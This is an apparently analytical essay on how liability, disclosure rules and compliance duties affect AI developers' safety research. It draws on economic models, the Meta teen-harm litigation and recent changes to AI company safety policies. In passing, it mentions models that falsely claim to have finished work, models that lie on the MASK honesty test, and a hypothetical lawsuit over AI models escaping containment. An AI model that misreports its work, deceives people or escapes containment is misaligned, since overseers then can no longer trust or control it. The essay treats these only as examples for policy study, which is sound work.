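Shavell (1992) worked out the general theory in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. As Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) summarise it in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, strict liability leads companies to gather the amount of information that is best for society and then to take the right amount of care. Under negligence, the outcome depends on whether courts judge a company's decision to become informed or only the care it then took.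 Shavell assumed that companies have no insurance and care only about average costs.

A negligence rule can also lead to too much research, according to another 1992 article, by Kaplow and Shavell. Suppose courts held the company liable whenever its precautions did not match the true danger, however expensive that danger was to discover. The company would pay up to $18 million for the study, because it would save $20 million in damages and add only $2 million in expected spending on the fix. Society gains at most $16 million from the study, so a study costing $17 million would be wasteful, but the company would still do it. Courts can avoid this by also considering whether the study was worth its price.

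### Proving what a company should have found out

American negligence law generally covers risks a defendant should have known about, so in principle a developer can't avoid liability by choosing not to investigate. In practice, a plaintiff may be unable to prove that the developer should have done a study it never did.

Shavell describes how hard it is for a court to judge whether a company should have investigated, since the court must decide whether the likelihood and value of success justified the cost at the time. A company may expect that the court will never learn it could have investigated. In the example, the study costs the company $3 million and skipping it costs $20 million if a court finds fault, so the company will skip the study if it thinks the chance of being found at fault is below 15%.

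A preliminary inquiry can create evidence that a company should have done a fuller study. Suppose there is at first a 10% chance that a court would conclude this, so skipping the study costs the company $2 million on average. Then an engineer writes a memo that describes the possible hazard and proposes the study, and the chance rises to 80%. Skipping would now cost $16 million, so the company does the study for $3 million. The memo has saved society $15 million but cost the company $1 million, which gives a manager who understands this a reason to discourage such memos. Legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court, can change the calculation.

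Causation creates a larger gap. Suppose the study would find the hazard only 40% of the time. It is still worth doing because it cuts society's expected loss from $20 million to $14.6 million. But a plaintiff who relies on constructive knowledge would fail, because she must show that the study would probably have found the hazard. Unless the court extends the loss-of-chance rule to AI, the company can skip the study without becoming liable on this theory. Much exploratory safety research probably has less than an even chance of finding any particular hazard, so constructive knowledge gives companies little reason to do it. Strict liability avoids this gap because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove what a study would have shown.

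Constructive knowledge is easier to prove once someone else has published the hazard. If a university team shows that a common training method makes models conceal errors, a plaintiff can cite the paper to argue that every developer using the method should have checked for the problem, even without an internal memo. A developer that publishes its own findings therefore makes it harder for its competitors to plead ignorance.

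Courts also excuse some harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Shavell accepts that this does not weaken deterrence if a company never considered the accident, because a cost it never thought about could not have influenced it. But he warns that companies may pretend not to have thought of accidents they did consider, and will have less reason to think about everything that could go wrong. The second problem seems especially serious for AI, where developers are still discovering how models fail.

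### When a duty to publish reduces testing

A company that must publish whatever it learns may choose to learn less. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that each sell a different product and can pay to find out how dangerous it is, at a cost that varies from firm to firm. Buyers know how dangerous such products are on average, but not how dangerous a particular product is or whether its maker has tested it. The paper compares two rules that both leave firms free not to test. One requires firms to publish what they learn, and the other lets them keep it private.

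In a model where firms are not liable for any harm and can withhold their test results, those with good results publish them and those with bad results do not. Buyers become suspicious of firms that publish nothing, but only up to a point, because some of those firms have never tested their products. A firm with bad results can therefore pass as one that has not tested.

Firms test less when they must publish the results. Bad results would reduce their sales, so testing is worth less to them. Buyers also assume that an untested product is of average danger, because they know the firm would have had to publish any results it had.

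Mandatory publication could leave the public better or worse off, because buyers learn everything that firms know, but firms know less. Polinsky and Shavell proved that either effect can be larger and could not find a simple condition for predicting which. Firms know less partly because a firm required to publish usually collects only some of its information's value to buyers. If demand follows a straight line, it collects exactly half. In that case, a test that costs $1 million and is worth $1.8 million to society would bring the firm only $900,000, so the firm would not run it.

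Shavell (1994) favours mandatory disclosure more clearly in an earlier article, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*. He concluded that people gather more information than is good for society when they may keep it to themselves, and that sellers should have to disclose what they know. Both articles find that people gather more information when they may keep quiet, but they differ on whether the extra information is worth having.

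Adding negligence to the 2010 model does not change its results, because firms in it always take due care in manufacturing and so never pay damages. This depends on a firm choosing its precautions before it learns how dangerous the product is. But in the $1 million study, the company can act on what it finds, and a developer may be happy to publish that it found a hazard and fixed it.

Under strict liability, the two disclosure rules lead to the same amount of testing. Buyers know that the firm will compensate them, so bad news does not stop them from buying. If buyers can protect themselves, for example by taking a drug only with meals, the firm even has a reason to volunteer bad news, because it pays for the accidents that a warning would prevent.

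The model covers only harm to customers. Customers may not mind much if an AI system helps criminals attack strangers, so a developer that published this hazard might lose few sales. It would worry more about regulators and plaintiffs, whom the model leaves out. The model also leaves out the value of one company's findings to other companies. That value is often large in AI safety, and it gives a developer less reason to pay for research than society would want.

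Polinsky and Shavell write that mandatory publication would clearly be better than voluntary publication if the government could dictate exactly which tests firms must do. Governments already require some tests, but imperfectly. American rules require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and to test mattresses against a flame for 30 minutes but not for the toxicity of the smoke. AI rules have a similar weakness if they name topics, such as biological weapons, and let the developer choose how hard to test.

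Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) expect reporting to have the opposite effect. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, they argue that a duty to report safety evaluation results could deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety, and that outside scrutiny would push less cautious companies to invest more. Their argument is plausible if people notice when a result is missing. If regulators and large customers expect a particular test for every new model, a developer that has not run it cannot pass for average the way untested firms can in the 2010 model.

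Kolt and colleagues also propose that only developers that contribute safety information should receive information from the others. This would give a company a reason to produce findings, because it could exchange them for its competitors'. They present no evidence that reporting has increased spending on safety, so their disagreement with Polinsky and Shavell is between two theories.

### When a company does not expect to pay for all the harm

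A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it may ignore the part of a disaster's damages that exceeds its assets. In the example, a start-up with $12 million in assets would expect to lose only $2.4 million by skipping the study (20% × $12 million). Doing the study would cost it more than that under either constructive knowledge or strict liability. The study becomes worthwhile for the company at $15 million of assets under constructive knowledge and $25 million under strict liability. The strict liability threshold is higher because the company also has to pay for the harm that remains after the fix.

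Even the largest developers could not pay for the worst accidents. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model will do $1 trillion of damage. Society should be willing to pay up to $100 million to remove that risk, but a company worth $50 billion can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $5 million. Shavell gives the example of an extra concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which would help only in an accident that would bankrupt the owner anyway. Liability gives AI developers a similarly weak reason to study catastrophes, though it may still encourage them to study ordinary accidents.

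Companies also avoid liability when nobody traces the harm to them. If only one accident in ten led to a successful lawsuit, a strictly liable company that skipped the study would expect to pay $2 million in damages. That is less than it would expect to pay if it did the study, so it would skip it. It would do the study if more than one accident in six led to a successful lawsuit. This threshold is low because the study costs little compared with the harm it prevents. If the study cost $10 million, it would still be worth doing for society, but the company would do it only if more than two accidents in three led to successful lawsuits.

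Research can make harm easier to trace, because a plaintiff may use a study to show that the model caused her injury. Suppose victims would win 20% of the time without the study and 80% of the time with it. If skipping the study costs the company $4 million under strict liability and doing it costs $4.6 million, the company will skip it. So even strict liability can discourage research if the findings help victims prove causation.

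Shavell proposes raising damages to make up for the cases in which injurers escape liability. If they escape half the time, those held liable should pay double. But American courts award punitive damages mainly for bad conduct, and a company that knew about a danger and did nothing about it is an obvious target. That can discourage companies from researching hazards that may have no affordable fix.

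Suppose half the hazards the study could find are of this kind, and the model is useful enough to stay on sale anyway. Under strict liability, running the study would cost the company $13 million on average, still less than the $20 million for skipping it. If juries also awarded more than $70 million in punitive damages whenever the company had known of the hazard, skipping the study would be cheaper. Courts could reduce this effect by punishing deliberate ignorance as severely as knowledge. Where a good fix exists, the threat of punitive damages doesn't discourage the study and gives the company another reason to make the fix.

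Insurance also weakens the incentive to investigate. Bajtelsmit and Thistle point out that a company that does not know how dangerous its product is can buy insurance at the average price, but pays more if it learns that the product is dangerous. In the example, the study is still worth doing because the fix is so effective. But if the fix cut the harm only from $100 million to $80 million, a company that did the study would pay $19 million on average, slightly less than the $20 million premium for an uninformed company, with a 20% chance of paying $91 million. A cautious company might prefer to pay the premium and remain ignorant. An insurer could restore the incentive by offering a large enough discount to companies that do the study.

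Some research is profitable whatever the liability rule. Even under an actual-knowledge standard, the company would do the study if the results made the model worth $3 million more to customers. A model that claims to have finished work it never started is a poor product, so a developer has commercial reasons to find out why it does this. Customers pay less for research on rare catastrophes or on crimes against strangers. Some of that research also produces alarming results that may attract regulators, for example when a team trains a model to deceive people in order to study deception. Liability would be most useful for research that customers do not pay for, but the problems of limited assets and proof are worst there.

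### When documents are cheaper than knowledge

A company that fears lawsuits wants to be able to prove that it was careful, and this can lead it to take precautions that are useful only as evidence. Shavell gives the example of a doctor who has listened to a patient's heart but worries that a court will not believe it. The doctor may order an unnecessary electrocardiogram because it leaves a record.

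He also shows why such doubts usually lead to more precautions. In his example, moderate care is best for society, but courts mistake it for no care a third of the time. They rarely make that mistake about high care, so its expected costs, including care and possible damages, are 5.45, compared with 6.3 for moderate care. People therefore take high care. The precautions in his example reduce accidents a little, but a company could also spend the extra money on something that only looks like a precaution.

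In the study example, suppose a court would find the company careless half the time if it skipped the study. Skipping it would then cost the company $10 million on average. For $500,000, the company could instead produce policies, checklists and signed approvals that provide no information about the hazard but cut the chance of being found careless to 10%. Skipping the study would then cost $2.5 million, including the documents, while doing it would cost $3 million. The company would buy the documents, and the expected loss to society would be $20.5 million instead of $5 million.

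The company chooses the documents over the study only because the court cannot tell that nobody looked for the hazard. If an expert witness could show the jury that the checklists had nothing to do with the hazard, the documents would not help, and the company would do the study. In this example, buying the documents is better for the company only if they reduce its chance of being found careless to below 12.5%.

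A state can easily prove that a developer filed an incident report after the 72-hour deadline, but it needs expert evidence to prove that a test for biological weapons knowledge was too easy. If officials mostly enforce rules whose violations are easy to prove, developers have reason to spend more of their effort on those rules. The loss to safety research may be greater than the amount spent on compliance, because the people who can explain a safety test to a regulator are often those who would otherwise be designing the next one. Evidence is needed to establish whether companies have actually cut research to produce documents.

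Kierans and colleagues argue, by contrast, that documentation lowers developers' liability and improves safety. They cite a study of nuclear security in which Decker and Rauhut interviewed judges, lawyers and insurers and concluded that thorough governance records could reduce an operator's liability and make insurance and finance easier to obtain. In aviation, software standards such as DO-178C require records that let officials trace a program's development from start to finish. Kierans and colleagues say these rules have helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability.

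The arithmetic supports part of their argument. Suppose the company did the study and made the fix but kept poor records, and a court applying negligence law would wrongly hold it liable 30% of the time for the $10 million of harm that remained. Those errors would cost the company $600,000 on average. Good records that cost less would be worth keeping, and they would make the study more valuable, instead of replacing it, by letting the company prove that it had acted on the results.

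The evidence from judges and insurers is about liability rather than safety, and people who decide claims may reward good paperwork whether or not it prevents accidents. Kierans and colleagues describe such a failure in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. According to a study they cite, the country's system of nuclear governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, and serious safety problems persisted while operators followed formal procedures. Kierans and colleagues therefore want NIST's framework to call for records of how an organisation dealt with safety problems and why it accepted particular risks.

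Documentation is most likely to improve safety when a company has to do the work to write it and readers can check it. A report that gives the questions, the number of attempts and the model's failure rate is hard to produce honestly without running a test, and another expert could try to repeat the test. A company can write that it "has a robust process for identifying risks" without running any test. The Illinois audit could catch a developer that skipped the $1 million study only if the developer had promised to do it.

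## Evidence on whether liability moves resources from research to compliance

Companies that fear lawsuits might do less safety research, do the same amount but share it with fewer people, or move staff and money from research to compliance reporting. People who warn that liability harms research can mean any of these, and economic theory allows for all three.

Growth in compliance work or a drop in publications is easy to mistake for a cut in research. Suppose a developer has 90 people doing safety research and 10 writing reports, and two years later it has 110 doing research and 40 writing reports. Reporting has grown from 10% of the work to 27%, but the company is also doing more research. Similarly, if a developer used to publish 30 studies a year and now publishes 10, it may have dropped the other 20, or it may still be doing them without publishing the results.

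The most detailed evidence comes from lawsuits against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over its effects on young people. Plaintiffs obtained years of internal records, including messages about what to do with the company's research. Nothing as detailed is public about how an AI developer decides what to study.

### Research as evidence against Meta

More than a decade ago, Meta began hiring social scientists to study its effects on users, partly to show that it was serious about the risks of its products (Vanian, 2026, *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*). In March 2026, plaintiffs in two states used the researchers' findings to help win jury verdicts against the company.

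In New Mexico's case over deception and unfair business practices, a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had misled users about the safety of its platforms and set civil penalties of $375 million. *Landmark Verdicts Could Unleash New Legal Playbook Over Social Media Harms* (Lima-Strong, 2026) reports that the jurors applied the maximum of $5,000 per violation, which implies 75,000 violations. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent for designing features, such as endless scrolling, that hooked a woman who had used them as a child. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, and Meta has appealed, according to *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

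Eberly writes in *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* that jurors saw emails, presentations and the results of internal studies, including surveys about teenagers' harmful experiences on Instagram. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified at both trials, said the findings seemed to contradict the way Meta portrayed itself in public.

The contradiction between Meta's findings and its public statements mattered most in New Mexico, where much of the state's claim rested on what Meta had told users. Meta could have avoided that part of its liability by describing the risks accurately, without giving up any research. In Los Angeles, the findings could help show that Meta knew of a danger, whatever it had said publicly. A company can avoid that kind of evidence only by fixing the problem or not looking for it.

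In August a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly to fund treatment for young people, which brought the total in that case to $942 million. WWNO's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, so the total is less than six days' profit. Later that month Meta agreed to pay nearly all the states up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. EPIC, a privacy group, says that the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and communications. In March a Delaware court held that Meta's insurers did not have to cover damages from this litigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As L.A. jury deliberates, another social media lawsuit ends in $375 million* (2026). If that ruling stands, Meta will have to pay the damages itself.

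Sums of this size may affect what Meta studies in future. They do not explain the known cases in which it curtailed research, because the cases that can be dated happened between 2020 and 2023.

### Was it the lawsuits or the leak?

In 2020, Meta scientists and the survey firm Nielsen ran a study called Project Mercury on the effects of stopping Facebook use. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents that school districts quoted in a court filing. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports the districts' allegation that Meta then cancelled further work, did not publish the findings, and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted them. One researcher wrote that the study did show a causal effect on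 social comparison. Another employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble what tobacco companies had done. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

Meta's objection is partly reasonable, because people who have stopped using Facebook know that they have stopped, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and report that they do. But Meta could have paid for a better study of a risk this important, and according to the filing it called off further work instead. The filing is also one side's selection of documents that were not public at the time.

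Meta ended Project Mercury before Frances Haugen, a Facebook employee, leaked internal research in 2021, and before the federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health, which were under way as a combined case by October 2022. Fear of lawsuits could still have contributed to the decision, because a company can expect to be sued long before anyone sues it. But the reason quoted in the filing refers to press coverage, and Meta also had to worry about its reputation and possible new laws.

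Vanian dates the wider clampdown on Meta's research teams to the period after Haugen's leak. This timing does not show whether bad publicity or the risk of lawsuits caused the clampdown, because a leak creates bad publicity and also suggests to lawyers which records to request. The form of each restriction is a better clue to its purpose.

Limiting which employees can read a study makes a leak less likely but does little to protect the company in a lawsuit, because a court can order it to hand over restricted files. In July 2026 Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told a Tennessee jury that the company had kept the main findings of one of its largest studies from its own employees. The study documented young users' harmful experiences on Instagram (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears*). Béjar was testifying against Meta,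 but if he is right, the restriction looks more like a precaution against leaks and embarrassment than against liability.

Involving lawyers in research may let a company withhold discussions of a study from a court, but it will not stop a determined employee from leaking the study. Cancelling the study protects the company against both leaks and disclosure in court, so it is hard to infer the company's motive from the cancellation alone.

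Meta therefore seems to have restricted access mainly because of the leak, and to have brought in lawyers mainly because of the lawsuits. Nobody has published how many people worked in Meta's research teams each year or how many studies they started, so it is unknown how much the leak and the lawsuits each curtailed research overall.

### Lawyers' advice to Meta's researchers

The strongest evidence that liability itself affected research is a set of four internal documents. Meta gave them to the District of Columbia during a consumer protection lawsuit and then tried to take them back, arguing that they contained confidential legal advice. They date from November 2022 to July 2023, after the combined federal case had begun. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* gives their contents:

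- In two of them, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research that showed Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them.
- One concerns lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits.
- One recounts legal advice about a presentation on teenagers' exposure to harmful content, which researchers had planned to give to executives.

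Legal privilege does not extend to advice that furthers a crime, a fraud or comparable misconduct. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams applied this exception and ordered Meta to hand over the documents. She found probable cause that Meta had sought and followed advice meant to obscure its liability. Probable cause is a low standard, and she expressly left open whether Meta had acted on the advice. Meta did not dispute the content of the messages. But it said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

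Federal judges have been more favourable to Meta. In January 2026, one held that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain documents about Meta's research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). That month, a federal judge also found that Meta had not tried to destroy evidence by editing internal documents, and let it keep some communications confidential if it produced complete versions of the documents (Yuan, 2026, *Meta didn't engage in evidence destruction in social media case*). In May, a magistrate judge ruled that messages in which Meta's lawyers urged changes to a slide deck were privileged, but ordered Meta to produce more versions of the deck (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*).

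The District of Columbia's highest court declined in July to overturn Judge Williams's order. It held only that her reading of the exception was not a clear and indisputable error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that had asked the court to reverse the order. The Chamber fears that companies will lose protection for routine legal advice. The concern is reasonable because lawyers often tell clients to write more carefully.

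The courts disagreed about privilege, but both were considering lawyers' requests to change research documents. If lawyers block a study, the company does less research. If they only remove a finding from a report, the research still exists, but colleagues who read the report may not learn about a problem they could fix. The four documents cover less than eight months at one company, so they are good evidence that lawyers gave such advice but cannot show how often lawyers gave it or how many studies they stopped.

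The federal orders may also lead careful lawyers to intervene earlier. If a company has to produce every version of a document, editing the final version does little to keep a finding out of court, so a lawyer who wants to do that would have to act before anyone writes the first draft.

Former employees can also describe what happened. In December 2025, a federal judge refused to block a former Meta researcher from disclosing, in pre-trial testimony, information that the company considered privileged (Eslinger 2025, *Meta Can't Block 'Disgruntled' Researcher's Depo Responses*).

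### Risks that companies measured but did not report

Meta continued to measure risks after the lawsuits began. In 2023 it found that an Instagram feature had recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors in three months, and that 22% of those recommendations led to a follow request. *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube's Design*, a Knight-Georgetown Institute press release about its report *Measuring Risk*, gives these figures. The report compares internal documents disclosed in American lawsuits with Meta's and TikTok's assessments of the risks they pose to society, which the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of the largest platforms.

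The Institute found that the companies' public claims about safety consistently differed from their internal data. Internal records showed that often fewer than 2% of minors used tools such as screen-time limits and reminders to take a break. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not switch on an optional break feature. A regulator who knows only that such a feature exists may count it as a safeguard, even though almost no teenagers use it.

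This is good evidence that important research can go undisclosed even when a law requires a report. It is weaker evidence that liability was the reason, because a company might omit such figures to protect its reputation or avoid trouble with European regulators. The internal documents also came from lawsuits, in which plaintiffs look for the most damaging ones, and the Institute campaigns for changes to platform design. A fairer test would compare the reports of companies facing many lawsuits with those of similar companies facing few.

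The lawsuits made these figures public. So liability may give companies a reason to hide research and also let outsiders find it, though only years later and only at companies that plaintiffs choose to sue.

The August settlement gives outsiders another way to see Meta's data, through an independent auditor who will check Meta's compliance for five years. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor will have access to staff, raw data and internal communications. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) says that the public will get summaries and that the auditor can see only data that is not privileged. The exclusion of privileged data gives Meta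 a reason to involve lawyers in its most sensitive studies.

Some of the work these cases require is research. Meta will share data with a new independent research foundation if users consent, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*. The New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to try to develop a model within two years that predicts whether a user is under 13. Most of the other terms require neither research nor reports. For example, Meta must block teenagers' access overnight by default and respond to 90% of their reports of harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Lawsuits can therefore make a company spend much more on safety while hardly changing the balance between its researchers and its compliance staff.

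### Evidence from manufacturers and medical implants

In 1993 the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared product liability costs with research and development spending across many manufacturers. Firms with low or moderate liability costs spent more on developing products than they would have without those costs, while firms with very high costs spent less. At the average level in their sample, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%, for example from 2% to 2.3%.

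The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if firms were redesigning products to avoid claims over defective designs. It also means that the statement that liability reduces research is incomplete without some indication of how large the liability is.

In a study published in 2022, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo examined a case in which some firms faced a very large liability risk. Vitek made jaw implants containing material from the chemical company DuPont. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which was much richer. Suppliers of such materials then became reluctant to sell to implant makers. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this change. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others, while the material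 suppliers' own patenting did not change significantly.

The comparison with other devices makes this stronger evidence of cause than a fall in patents alone would be, since a general slump in medical innovation would have affected both groups. But patents for new implants don't measure research into how implants fail. And the decline happened because suppliers that earned little from implants could face enormous claims over them, not because implant makers moved engineers into compliance.

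AI developers have suppliers in a similar position. An outside laboratory might earn $500,000 for testing a model that could later cause billions of dollars in damage. If courts held testers liable for what they missed, some might stop testing, and developers would lose a source of safety research even if their own budgets did not change.

Galasso and Luo also found that companies developed more technology for reducing radiation after news reports in late 2009 that CT scanners had exposed patients to too much of it. They attribute the increase to greater public awareness of the risk rather than to liability. This suggests that customers' fear of an AI hazard may do as much as a lawsuit to get companies to work on it.

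### What it costs to return genetic results

Genomic researchers have debated the diversion of resources because returning results to participants costs money that could pay for more research. A related cost was part of the reason the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention decided not to go ahead with genetic research in its third National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which had collected samples from a large number of Americans. Obtaining adequate consent would have cost millions of dollars, according to an estimate from a private communication. That cost was for asking permission rather than for returning results or defending lawsuits, but the case shows that researchers may abandon a project when an obligation to participants becomes expensive enough.

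McKenzie, McRoy and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a genetic return of results service core*, give actual prices. They describe a unit at Washington University in St. Louis that helps researchers return results:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Storing a second sample, where needed | $10–30 per participant |
| Checking a participant's sequence for the standard list of treatable conditions | $70 per participant |
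| Appointment with a genetic counsellor | $400–500 per participant with a finding |

Between 1% and 3% of people have a reportable finding on that list. In a study of 1,000 participants, about 20 would need a counsellor, at a total cost of $88,000 to $110,000. That is about $100 per participant, or roughly $5,000 for each participant who receives a finding. The unit subsidises the counselling from a federal research grant and can sometimes bill a patient's insurance. The subsidies reduce the cost to the individual researcher, but the grant money could have supported other research.

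The cost also depends on how much researchers have to look for. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics has extended its list from 56 genes to 84, and a longer list means more findings to confirm and explain.

At this university, however, few researchers had taken on the cost. In August 2019 its review board had 710 active projects that included genomic research, and only 44 (6%) planned to return any results. McKenzie and colleagues reviewed 42 of the 44 and found three that planned to return findings from the College's list. The new unit received seven applications in its first two years. Clayton and McGuire had warned of a growing legal duty seven years earlier, but there was little sign at this university that fear of such a duty had moved money out of research.

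All of Us, the large federal research programme, recently stopped offering to return research results and began offering participants free clinical tests of selected genes through an outside company. McKenzie and colleagues point out that this duplicates work but may still be the most efficient solution. The change also leaves the researchers with less to do, which matters if the aim is to protect their time as well as their budget.

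These figures measure the cost of meeting an obligation that researchers have accepted. They do not measure the effect of liability, since American courts have not imposed a general duty to return results, and researchers who return them do so mainly for ethical reasons or because their funders expect it.

### What is known about AI developers

Soon after the Meta verdicts, Vanian wrote that AI companies had to decide whether to keep funding research on how their products affect users or to suppress it. Eberly reports that researchers worry AI companies may focus on how their models behave and pay less attention to how they affect people, especially children. A company might well do that to avoid Meta's situation, because plaintiffs used studies of users against Meta. It might also do so because research on models improves its products. Neither Vanian nor Eberly gives figures on how much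 of either kind of research the companies do.

No leading AI developer publishes a budget that separates safety research from compliance reporting, or says how many hours go into a system card, a risk report or the summaries that California requires. Any estimate of the share of safety staff that the new laws have moved to paperwork, including zero, would therefore be a guess.

The few public figures on resources mostly predate the laws. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team researching how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. Later that year Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of highly advanced AI remained. One of the disbanded team's leaders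 said on leaving that safety had become a lower priority than products. None of this suggests that the resources went to legal or regulatory compliance.

The number of published papers is another possible measure. In a 2024 report, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, or fewer than three a month in total. Repeating the count would show whether publication has fallen since the new laws, but not whether the companies are doing less research or publishing less of it. Developers also report many findings in system cards and blog posts, so a fall in papers could mean that results have moved there.

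Even for a single release, outsiders can be unable to tell whether a developer skipped safety research or did it without publishing it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an update that Google made in February 2026 to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework promises new evaluations when a model's performance improves materially. When asked whether it had published any, Google first replied that the evaluations of the earlier model applied, and then that it had carried out additional ones. If the second answer is right, Google did the research but the public did not see it.

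### Why Anthropic changed its safety policy

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety requirements. This is the best documented case of an AI company weakening a safety commitment. Gallagher quotes two people at Anthropic on the reasons, in an article that presents the findings of the Midas Project, a critic of the company.

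Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had concluded a model was dangerous enough to cross a threshold, it might have had to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

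Both explanations are about competition, and neither mentions lawsuits. But Karnofsky describes the same kind of incentive as the theory of liability does. Under the old policy, finding a dangerous capability could seriously hurt the company, so it had a reason to hope that its tests would find nothing. Lawsuits are only one of several ways a finding can hurt a company. If Karnofsky is right about the pressure, the revision may have made it easier for Anthropic's staff to report alarming results, but it also removed a promise that would have limited what the company could do after finding them. However, he and Kaplan were defending their employer's decision, and the company's internal test records would be better evidence than their accounts.

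xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faced a similar problem with a numerical limit. Its framework of August 2025 said that it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Gallagher does not show that xAI trained the model to pass, but when a company sets its own limit and runs its own test, a score just below the limit proves little.

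SB 53 may have had a more direct effect on Anthropic's separate compliance framework. Gallagher writes that the company published this much thinner document to satisfy the law, just before it took effect. She thinks Anthropic was trying to promise as little as possible in the document that the state can enforce.

That reading is plausible and fits the incentive SB 53 creates by fining developers that break their own frameworks, but it is not evidence that compliance took researchers away from their work. A thin document takes less time to write than a detailed one, and keeping it separate may let the safety team revise its own policy without worrying that each new sentence could lead to a fine. Two frameworks, regular risk reports and summaries for California require more writing than one policy, but only Anthropic knows how much more, and whether the people doing it would otherwise have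 been running experiments.

Some published commitments lead to research. In the same month as the revision, Anthropic set a goal of building its own method for finding jailbreaks. That goal led to research because it committed the company to finding something out.

### Records that would answer the question

The most useful data would be a list of every safety study a developer proposed, with the date, the cost, the result, who stopped it (if anyone did) and why, and who was allowed to read it. Such a list would separate studies the company never did from studies it did and kept private. Staff time records starting before January 2026 would show whether SB 53 had moved anyone from research to reporting.

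Because SB 53's main duties apply only to companies above a revenue threshold, a researcher could compare companies on either side of it before and after the law took effect, much as Galasso and Luo compared implants with other devices. But there are few companies to compare, and the largest differ from the others in many ways besides their legal duties. A difference between the two groups would have to be very large before a researcher could confidently attribute it to the law.

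Starting in 2028, Illinois's auditors could collect some of this information if the state asked for it, but the law does not require them to report on what research a developer chose to do.

To judge what was lost, someone who understands the research would have to read the proposals rather than only count the studies that were stopped. If lawyers stopped 5 of 200 proposed studies, the loss might look small, but those five could be the ones about the most serious hazards.

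## Legal protections for safety research and disclosure

Some of Meta's lawyers advised researchers to leave findings out of reports because investigators could use them. In American civil cases, each side must also hand over relevant documents before trial, in a process called discovery. Legislators and judges have made some exceptions so that organisations can study their failures without supplying evidence to their opponents.

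### Repairs after an accident

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, bars plaintiffs from using a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. For example, if a shop replaces a loose stair rail the day after a customer falls, the customer cannot present the repair to the jury as an admission of fault.

The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for it. The first was that a repair is weak evidence of fault, because careful people also repair things after accidents they could not have foreseen. The committee quoted an English judge who rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The second reason, which the committee gave more weight, was that the law should not discourage people from making things safer.

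The rule covers policy changes as well as physical repairs, so it would probably keep OpenAI's rewritten safety framework out of a federal negligence case over its models' escape. But if OpenAI's witnesses testified that nobody could have contained the models better, the plaintiff could point to any stronger test environment the company had built since.

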